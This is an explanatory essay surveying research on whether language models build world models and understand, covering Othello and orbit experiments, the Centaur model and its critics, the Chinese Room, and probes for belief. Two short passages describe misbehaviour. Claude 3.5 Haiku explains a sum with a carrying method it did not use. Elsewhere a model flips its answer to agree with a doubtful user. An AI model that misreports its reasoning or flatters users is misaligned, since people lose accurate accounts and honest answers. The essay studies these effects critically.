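In the Othello version of their test, Vafa and colleagues assigned a 0 or a 1 to every board at random, trained a network further on a small sample of games with these labels, and looked at the labels it predicted for other games. They repeated this with many random sets of labels. Because the labels are random, the network can't learn the right label for a board outside the sample. But if it generalises from the board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

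Learning to predict Othello did not make a transformer more likely to rely on the board in a new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The networks did tend to group together boards that allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained some of them to output the board, the boards they produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. A network that has learned only to predict legal moves doesn't need to represent anything more than which moves are legal.

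These scores are compatible with the success of the edits to Othello-GPT because the tests measure different things. The edits show that changing the encoded board changes the network's moves. A network does well on the inductive bias test only if its outputs also depend on nothing else about a game, including the order of the moves. A network that encoded both the board and the move order could base its moves on the board and still fail the inductive bias test.

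For the orbits, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the main test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 100 new tasks, each of which depended in a simple way on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

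The experimenters also trained the network to predict force directly. After seeing 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force roughly proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. It found a different formula for each of the other four samples. When the experimenters gave a predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law, so the program was not at fault.

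### What it took to get Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the network had failed and changed its design until signs of Newton's law appeared.

Liu and colleagues began with the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, such a network has no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. After training, its token vectors matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances poorly will have trouble with a law that depends on distance. Using fewer intervals helped, as did giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers.

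Using plain numbers instead of tokens caused a new problem. When the network fed its own predictions back in, small errors built up, and planets flew off into space or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. It then predicted better than any version with tokens, but it still did not follow Newton.

The last change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. For a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

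r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)(Δt)².

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force on it divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. A network given only the last two positions can compute those terms easily, so it mainly has to learn the acceleration. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them instead.

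Linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly with two positions (an R² of about 0.999) but less well with a hundred (about 0.9). For the shape of the ellipse, R² rose from about 0.9 with two positions to about 0.998 with a hundred.

The networks given more of the past also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This counts against the view that better prediction pushes a network towards representing the causes of its data. Here, the better predictor represented the orbit's shape, while the force appeared most clearly in a network restricted to a small part of the past.

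The reply shows that the transformer's failure wasn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that a network can discover Newton's law unaided. Liu and colleagues gave the network two positions because they already knew the form of the law. All of their planets orbited the same sun, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment. They also tested for the force only with probes, which can provide evidence that a network encodes the force but not that it uses it.

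### Places, dates and situations in ordinary text

Researchers have found similar structures in models of ordinary language. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activity of Llama 2 models to read the coordinates of places and the dates connected with people and events. Liu and colleagues write that a map of the world emerges when one projects the model's vectors onto a suitable plane.

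A language model's internal map of places is less surprising than it seems. Texts about Lyon often mention other places in south-east France, so a model that tracks which names occur together will learn a good deal about where places are. But the fact that researchers can read a map from the model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it to answer which of two cities is further north. To find out, researchers would have to move a city on the internal map and check whether the answers changed to match.

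*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied models processing texts about changing situations. It introduced a method for reading the state of the situation from a model's activity and for modifying the state represented there. Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who cite the paper as a forerunner of their own work, say more cautiously that the evidence shows the activity encodes the situation at least weakly.

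Probes can also mislead more easily with ordinary language, because many features of a text occur together. Some researchers trained probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true. Millière and Buckner report that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found such probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as the plain style of an encyclopedia. A successful probe still shows that the model's internal activity correlates with something, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, but it is hard to work out what.

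The results from games apply only partly to ordinary text. They show that a network trained to predict sequences can form and use a representation of what the sequences describe. But the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, while a recipe leaves out most of what happens in the pan. Games of random legal moves also contain no mistakes, so tracking the board never makes a network worse at predicting the moves. A base model that tracks the facts will predict text less well whenever the writer gets them wrong, as in the example of Sydney.

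Ordinary text is also more like championship games than random ones, since people write about some situations far more than others. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games represented the board less accurately and less coherently than the one trained on random games. Karvonen attributes this to too few games, and his own chess networks, trained on over a hundred times as many human games, encoded the board almost perfectly. Language models have vast amounts of text but also a far larger world to cover, so they may represent what people often describe accurately and the rest patchily.

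A full test of whether a model uses the proportion of butter to yolk in a hollandaise recipe would start with a probe that reads this proportion from the model's activity. The researchers would then edit the activity so that the probe read twice as much butter, without changing the recipe, and ask the model for advice. If the model used the proportion, it should now warn that the sauce may split. It should also give a suitable answer when asked how many more yolks to add, because a changed warning alone could come from a local rule about too much butter.

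## Whether matching human behaviour means sharing human processes

A network that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict the same orbit as a network that computes the force on the planet. Similarly, a language model may give the same answers as people through a different process.

A pendulum clock and a quartz clock can show the same time using different mechanisms. In the pendulum clock, a falling weight keeps a pendulum swinging and gears count the swings. In the quartz clock, a battery makes a sliver of quartz vibrate 32,768 times a second and a circuit counts the vibrations. The clocks are output-equivalent, meaning that they give the same output in the same circumstances. Two systems are procedurally equivalent if they also reach their outputs by the same steps. Whether the clocks are procedurally equivalent depends on how finely we describe the steps. Both count a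 regular movement, which a sundial does not, but they have almost nothing else in common. Anyone who claims that a model works as people do should therefore specify the level of detail at which the two are meant to match.

Whether two systems produce the same output also depends on the circumstances. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock may show the same time, but if someone lays both on their backs, the pendulum clock stops and the quartz clock keeps going. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines how researchers draw conclusions about the mind from a network's humanlike performance. Clocks with the same works will show the same time, but clocks with different works can too. Agreement can still be evidence of shared works, and it is strong evidence if clocks with different works would probably have disagreed. Tests in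 unusual circumstances are therefore the most informative.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out only its last digit, using components that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two results give the exact answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

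When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which was not the one it had used. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. It probably gave this explanation because people usually describe carrying when they explain addition in writing, and the model had learned to predict such explanations. But to predict sums, a model only needs to get the digits right, by whatever method.

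The two methods should also fail on different problems. A child who forgets to carry answers 85 to 36 + 59, but can't make this mistake with 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. A model whose rough estimate came out ten too low could make the same error on either sum. So the answers to well-chosen problems might be enough to distinguish the methods, as with the two subtraction bugs.

The example shows that a model can match people's answers and explanations without following the procedure those explanations describe. People may not always follow it either. Many adults would add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, and some of them might still describe carrying if asked. The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the network, which leaves out part of the computation.

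### A model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), describe a much broader attempt to match human behaviour, a model called Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total, and trained the new ones on a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into English. The collection, Psych-101, records more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In one experiment, for example, the transcript contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each choice and the points it won or lost. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of people's choices.

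They tested it on people whose data they had held back, and on tasks that weren't in Psych-101. They compared it with Llama without the extra training, and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the model's average loss in each test.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
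|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments where they were compared. The result for three slot machines is impressive because Psych-101 contained games with two machines and more than three, but none with three. The logic result is less impressive. The problems came from a law school admission test, which normally has five options per question, so someone guessing would give each option a probability of 20 percent.

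Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur captures human cognition, not only human choices. In one of their experiments, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur, like the participants, predicted people's moves much better (64 percent correct) than the artificial player's (35 percent). Centaur's uncertainty about a choice was also a better predictor than Llama's of how long people took to make it.

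The researchers also tried to use the models' internal activity to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people, who had been scanned while playing a game in which each choice led to a second one. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur's training had included no brain data. This is good evidence that the training moved the model's internal states closer to something in the brain. But the brain and the model both have to keep track of which choices were rewarded, and they might do so by very different steps. As with a probe, the correlation shows that the information is present in both systems, but not how either one uses it.

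To test how unusual these results are, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the same two-choice game without training them on it. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Models without the extra training could also match brain activity closely. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against the "ascription fallacy", in which researchers infer that a system uses the same mechanisms as people because it matches their performance.

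One of Binz and colleagues' own examples illustrates the problem. In an experiment on shopping decisions, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. So Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. (On a measure where lower is better, the new rule scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.)

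This is the best argument for Centaur as a scientific tool, because the model helped psychologists find a simple theory they had missed. But a one-sentence rule and a network with 70 billion weights fitted the same choices equally well, so we can't tell from the fit which of them, if either, works as people do.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting someone's next choice can be much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the rates swap after 50 turns. Most people settle on the better machine and change over some time after the swap. A program that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never leave the first machine it picks.

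Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this game to compare Centaur's predictions with the choices it made when it played by itself. Instead of people, they compared it with a standard formula for learning from reward,

V ← V + α(r − V).

V is the reward a player expects from a machine, r is the reward the player just received, and α is how fast the player learns. Namazova and colleagues set α to 0.5. A player who expected 0.8 from a machine would then expect 0.4 after one turn without a reward and 0.2 after two, and would soon try the other machine.

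Centaur predicted the formula's choices better than Llama did. But when the models played by themselves, Llama's switching between machines was much closer to the formula's. Centaur switched less reliably, and in some games it never switched.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task, in which people have either one free choice between two slot machines or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's share of good choices did not depend on the number of free choices, or rise over the six choices, in the way people's did. These findings may be compatible, since two players can earn similar scores while playing differently.

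In a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, players have to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. So Centaur's training made it better at continuing records of human behaviour, but did not reliably make it behave like a person when it had no human choices to follow.

### Longer lists and missing instructions

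Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. They tested the model under conditions that differed from the original experiments. Psychologists measure short-term memory by asking people to repeat lists of digits. Most people manage about seven, but Centaur recalled 256. In a reaction-time test, it produced times of 1 millisecond, whereas people need roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a light.

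The memory result is less surprising because a model still has the whole list in its input, whereas a person has to remember the digits after they disappear. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found similar behaviour in other models, all of which could repeat more than 50 digits. *CogBattery* (2026), which compared 54 models with people, points out that such scores don't measure memory capacity when the list remains visible.

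More tellingly, *CogBattery* found that models and people had difficulty with different lists. The models were right on 75 percent of nine-digit lists, and people on 33 percent. But when they had to repeat only three digits in reverse order, the models were right 61 percent of the time and people 96 percent. A limit that made the models forget long lists would not remove the gap on short, reversed ones.

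Experimenters have no reason to give volunteers a list of 256 digits, so Centaur had no examples of how people fail at it. It might have inferred that people forget long lists, since this is common knowledge in its original training text, but it could match people on ordinary lists without doing so. The experimental data therefore couldn't distinguish the human procedure from one that gives the same results on ordinary lists.

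Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. They think Centaur's method would fit data with that pattern as readily as real human data if the model were trained on it. They also point out that Centaur was given transcripts of experiments in which people had often seen pictures or responded under time pressure. A fair comparison would require giving people the transcripts too.

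Other critics removed information instead. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had found that Centaur still predicted people's choices well after they deleted crucial parts of the instructions. But it might have worked out the missing parts from what remained. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made larger changes, using the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best:

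- **No instructions.** They kept only the record of what happened on each turn.
- **Choices only.** They removed everything except the list of buttons the person had pressed.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with misleading ones. When given only the list of choices, it did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as how often people repeat their last choice. But they also found that on every task Centaur's predictions were significantly more accurate with the original instructions than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information they removed.

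The runs with misleading instructions are weaker evidence than they seem. Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that followed instructions would always answer J, but Centaur's training rewarded it for predicting what people do, not for following instructions. The record still showed a person repeatedly pressing other buttons, so a reader who understood the instruction might conclude that the person was ignoring it. The result for choices alone is stronger evidence against Centaur, because if a model can beat the psychologists' models without any information about the task, beating them is not good evidence that it has captured how people do the task. Namazova and colleagues add that the comparison disadvantages the psychologists' models, which researchers normally fit to each person separately.

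Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the researchers behind Centaur did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings. In the same article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that a test of four tasks doesn't refute the wider programme but does shift the burden of proof. The *Nature* paper already concedes part of the critics' argument, since it describes turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

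### Problems that take both people and models longer

People and models may also resemble each other in how much work a problem takes. In a *PNAS* study, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

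According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, the models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, both for individual problems and for whole types. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. The most demanding type was puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. Nobody had designed the models to resemble people in this way.

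The finding rules out some procedures, such as a lookup table, which would take about the same time over every problem. But many different procedures need more steps for harder problems, because those problems have more parts. Someone who multiplies on paper and someone who uses an abacus will both take longer over larger numbers. The models had also learned from written solutions, in which people tend to write more about difficult problems. De Varda and Fedorenko conclude that the models resemble people in one respect, but leave open whether the two represent problems in similar ways.

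The number of tokens also doesn't show what the tokens contribute. De Varda points out that a trace may contain mistakes or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and takes this as a sign that the actual computation happens elsewhere in the network.

### Imitating one person's thinking

Comparisons with the average person can hide differences between individuals. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pick up one person's way of thinking and apply it to something new. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and grouped each person's papers by topic. They then gave a model a researcher's work on earlier topics and asked it to approach a problem from the newest topic as that researcher would. This comes close to Christiano's question of whether models copy people's steps, although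 the model had to copy them from a few papers.

Three senior doctoral students rated outputs for 100 of the researchers. They judged that GPT-5.1 had transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2 percent of cases, and that a Qwen model had never done so. In most cases, they thought the model had simply imitated the earlier research, for instance by reusing a favourite method where it didn't fit. With other papers on the newest topic, the success rates were still only 4 percent for GPT-5.1 and 1 percent for the Qwen model.

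An automated judge also scored how closely each output matched the real paper, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no earlier papers, 3.62 with the researcher's own and 3.49 with someone else's. Giving the model the researcher's own papers therefore did not improve the match, and giving it another person's made the match worse.

These results count against the claim that current models readily extract a person's way of thinking from their work. They are weaker evidence about whether models can do so at all, because the task is hard and the raters agreed only moderately. It would help to know how often a close colleague would succeed. Gu and colleagues also used the introductions to finished papers as the record of each researcher's thinking, so a model that had correctly inferred how someone thinks might still fail to reproduce how they write introductions.

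### A proof that humanlike behaviour can't be learned

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that a system that learns from data cannot feasibly match even people's outputs. They imagine a learner that receives examples of situations and what people do in them. It has to find a program, within some length limit, that behaves as people might in a new situation, but only somewhat more often than chance. They claim to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows explosively as the situations become more complex.

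The proof shows that a fast learner could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution:

1. Suppose a fast learner exists.
2. Now take a collection of examples from an unknown source, with a guarantee that either some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. The problem is to find out which is true.
3. Run the learner on the examples and test the program it finds on new ones. If that program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is none, because the learner would have found something better than chance.
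4. The fast learner therefore solves this problem quickly. But earlier work had shown that a fast solution would also provide fast solutions to a huge class of problems, known as NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.
5. So there is no fast learner.

The steps follow from one another, but the source in step 2 can be anything, including one designed to hide its pattern, as encryption does. The proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every such source. Michael Guerzhoy objected in 2024 that human behaviour is not an arbitrary source. It may have regularities that make it much easier to learn, and that a particular kind of network may be well suited to finding. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to factor every large number, but a number that ends in a long row of zeros is easy to factor.

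Van Rooij and colleagues stress that they gave the learner generous conditions, such as error-free examples and a free choice of method. But the difficulty comes from allowing any source at all, not from bad data or a poor method, so these conditions don't make the result more impressive. To repair the proof, they would have to show that human behaviour in particular is as hard to learn as the worst cases, which would require a precise account of human behaviour.

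Existing models also make the practical conclusion hard to accept. Centaur predicts people's choices better than chance in many experiments, and language models predict what people write far better than chance. A defender can reply that these tasks are a small part of human life, and that the proof concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but then the theorem doesn't show how humanlike a particular model of a given size can be. The proof also concerns only outputs, so even a repaired version would leave open whether a model that matches people at some task uses the same process.

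## What it would take to understand

A language model could work very differently from a person and still understand what it writes, unless understanding requires a particular process or something that no process supplies. People who argue about whether models understand often disagree about what understanding requires, as well as about the models. Some hold that running a program can never amount to understanding. Others ask only whether beliefs and goals explain what a system does. Others look for a certain kind of internal organisation, or for knowledge of causes that carries over to new cases. A model that gives sound advice about a split hollandaise might meet some of these standards and fail others.

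### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in papers written in Chinese, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English tells him which symbols to pass back in response. The rules are so good that his replies convince Chinese speakers that he understands the language, though he doesn't know that the papers contain questions. Searle argued that a computer running these rules would understand no more Chinese than he does, because it has nothing that he lacks.

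In later work he set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes, not their meanings.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols according to their shapes is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to have a mind.

The Chinese room supports the third step. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, but he attributed thought to what brains physically do and not to any program they run. If he was right, adding more text or more weights could not make a language model understand, because it would still be a program.

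One of the replies Searle discussed in his 1980 paper is the systems reply. Its defenders say that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer works only if a person understands whatever a system inside him understands. A defender can say that the memorised program understands Chinese although the man who runs it does not. That sounds strange, but the example is already strange, because the man has memorised a program that can discuss anything in Chinese.

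According to the robot reply, if the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man wouldn't know where they came from. Externalists about reference don't think he needs to know, so on their view the symbols might still be about the things in front of the camera. Searle also pointed out, correctly, that anyone who makes this reply concedes his conclusion about programs, since the reply adds a body to the program.

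In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the cells with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves in the right order. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thought. He compared it to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and Searle's argument doesn't show whether understanding is more like a rainstorm or a calculation. He also never identified the relevant property that nerve cells have and water pipes lack.

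### A network that learned its own rules

A person wrote the rules in Searle's room, but a language model acquires its rules in training. Nonzero's essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says this difference defeats Searle's argument. During training, a network arranges its word vectors into a kind of map, where a word's position captures many properties of the thing it names. The network uses this map to get from a question to an answer, whereas the man in the room has a rulebook that only turns one meaningless shape into another. A model that also processes images can recognise an apple in front of a camera, and the essay counts this as the link to the world that Searle thought computers lacked.

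Searle's argument survives this objection. He could replace the rulebook with the trained network's weights and do the arithmetic by hand. The map would be lists of numbers to him, and the closeness of two lists would be one more formal fact. He would treat the camera as he treated the robot's camera. But the map makes the thought experiment harder to trust, because what one person notices while doing the arithmetic is poor evidence about such a large process. If a network has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, each token takes about two trillion additions and multiplications. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 60,000 years to produce the first token of a reply.

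The words "by itself" also limit Searle's conclusion. A formal description of the program leaves out where the training text came from. Someone who thinks a model's words inherit their reference from that text could therefore accept Searle's argument and still hold that the model's word "apple" refers to apples. Even if they are right, the model may understand little about apples, just as a person can refer to quarks while understanding very little about them.

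Nonzero proposes that a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way brains do when people experience understanding. This definition makes the question easier to investigate, but anyone who accepts it has already rejected Searle's third step.

### Whether meaning needs consciousness

Many people may agree with Searle about the Chinese room because nothing in it seems to experience understanding. According to Nonzero, his 1980 paper does not mention consciousness, but by 2010 he said the argument also covered it. He also came to hold that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious.

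Other philosophers argue that meaning depends on experience. Willard Quine pointed out in 1960 that whenever a speaker sees a rabbit and says "rabbit", she also sees a set of connected rabbit parts. What causes her to say the word and how she uses it seem to fit both interpretations. Yet she knows that she means the animal, and these philosophers think only her experience of thinking about rabbits can explain this. If they are right, a model without experience means nothing by its words, however well it uses them. They still have to explain how experience could determine what she means when nothing else about her does. They also have to account for cases such as a person who unconsciously monitors a sound, and so seems to have a mental state about the sound without experiencing it.

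Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness would not be enough for meaning either. In his example, a person carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs that she cannot read. She is conscious and copies them on purpose, but they mean nothing to her. He concludes that meaning also requires commitment to claims that can be right or wrong for the system itself, and he thinks language models lack this. The example shows that consciousness isn't sufficient, but it is a poor comparison for a language model because the copier couldn't use the hieroglyphs to answer a question. His case against models also relies heavily on their being trained to predict probable text, but that training objective doesn't determine what they do once trained.

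Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that being committed to a claim means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you responsible, and that no ability can give a system that position. This is plausible as an account of responsibility, but understanding may not require that anyone can hold you responsible. For example, a hermit may understand why his sauce split even though he answers to nobody.

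In July 2026 researchers reported evidence of a shared workspace inside a language model, made up of representations that the model can put into words. The finding recalls global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. He proposed that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech. Ned Block distinguishes this availability from experience, or what it is like to be in a state. A workspace in a model would be evidence that some information is widely available in it. To infer experience, we would also need to show that availability is all that experience requires, in a network as well as in a brain. The model's descriptions of its states can't settle this, because it learned from many people's descriptions of their experiences.

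### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them lets us predict it reliably across many situations. He thought it was a mistake to look for some further inner fact that makes it a believer. To predict a system this way, we ask what it would be rational for it to do, given those beliefs and goals. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and distinguished it from using the laws of physics or assuming that the system will work as designed. People who play against a chess program usually adopt the intentional stance, because they can't calculate the program's next move but can expect it to protect its queen.

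We can often predict what a language model will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. If a user says her guest is allergic to eggs and asks for a sauce, we can predict that the model won't suggest hollandaise by assuming that it is trying to help and believes hollandaise contains eggs. Nobody could make this prediction by inspecting the model's weights.

Attributing beliefs to a model is difficult because its answers can change with the wording of the question. Suppose it answers that a fresh yolk will rescue a split sauce, but answers the opposite when the user sounds doubtful. No single belief about yolks explains both answers. We could instead suppose that the model wants to agree with the user, or that one of the answers came from chance in how tokens are chosen. People also give inconsistent answers to leading questions. But if we need a new explanation for each change of wording,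 the beliefs we attribute to the model no longer help us predict its answers. Dennett's test depends on how well such predictions work, so a model might pass it for eggs in hollandaise and fail it for fresh yolks.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make stability the central question. They find quite strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world. They think a model also needs robust dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires, so that the best explanation of what it writes is that it is pursuing goals. They consider models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence that models have the necessary plans.

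Cappelen and Dever avoid this search for conditions by starting from the ordinary act of answering a question. They then infer beliefs from answers. Millière and Buckner explain that this inference depends on holism about the mind, the view that we can't rationally attribute a mental act without also attributing the beliefs and intentions that make sense of it.

Instability is less of a problem for this argument, at least at its start, because a witness who changes her story has still answered the question twice. Holism lets the argument move from answers to beliefs, but it also gives anyone with good reason to deny that chatbots have beliefs an equally good reason to deny that they literally answer questions. People also say that a timetable answers their question about the last train, and nobody infers that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that this is loose talk. To show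 that talk about chatbots isn't equally loose, they would need evidence other than how people talk, such as how the systems behave or what happens inside them.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers have tried to settle the matter by finding beliefs in a model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner describe four standards that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for such a search:

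- **Accuracy.** The internal state tracks what is true.
- **Coherence.** It is logically consistent, so a model that treats a sentence as true treats its negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when it produces text.

The truth probes that did worse than chance on negated sentences fail the coherence standard. A probe could fail in this way if it only detected whether the words in a sentence usually go together. It would correctly accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Japan". But it would also accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Japan", getting both wrong, while guessing would get about half of the negated sentences right. The failure discredits those probes as detectors of belief, but the models may still have had beliefs that the probes missed.

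Degrees of belief are no easier to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street criticise three ways of measuring them. When a model states that it is 90 percent sure, that statement is subject to chance like any other text it generates. Asking the question many times and counting the answers gives results that depend on the temperature the user has set. Token probabilities are more direct, but they are probabilities of wordings. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might begin a correct answer with "Canberra", "It's" or "Australia's", so a low probability for "Canberra" need not mean a low degree of belief that Canberra is the capital.

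David Chalmers has suggested looking for states that function in some of the ways beliefs do, without requiring them to match human beliefs. This seems the most promising approach, because a model may have a state that tracks facts and guides its answers in one subject but not in others. The ordinary meaning of "belief" doesn't settle whether such a state counts as one.

### Concepts, facts and principles

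Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz hold that understanding consists in grasping connections. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they distinguish three tiers of understanding and describe mechanisms for each.

At the lowest tier, a system understands a concept if it connects the different ways the same thing can appear. The main example is a feature, a direction in a network's internal activity, that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The feature was active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge or only described it, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of the bridge. Its activity was highest only when the input involved the bridge. When the researchers set the feature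 to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The range of inputs is strong evidence that the representation is general. The edit also shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, though it set the feature to an extreme value that never occurs in normal use. Sparse autoencoders have also produced interpretable features from networks with random weights, so a feature that seems to stand for something needs tests like these before anyone draws conclusions from it.

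The next tier is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting concepts in ways that match the facts. In a transformer, much of this happens in a part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The weights in that part can turn the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge into a sum of other directions, such as those for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". Later parts of the network can then use these facts. Beckmann and Queloz also give Othello-GPT as an example of a network that tracks a changing situation.

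Stored facts fit the paper's own account of understanding less well, because that account requires more than accumulating facts. A model that retrieves "San Francisco" whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up may not grasp why anyone built a bridge there.

The highest tier is understanding a principle that unifies many facts. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13 after going once round the clock. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. This late jump, called grokking, occurred only when the training also penalised large weights, which discouraged the network from storing a long list of memorised sums.

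The researchers worked out the method that the network had found. It represents each number as an angle on a circle. It then combines the angles for a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as

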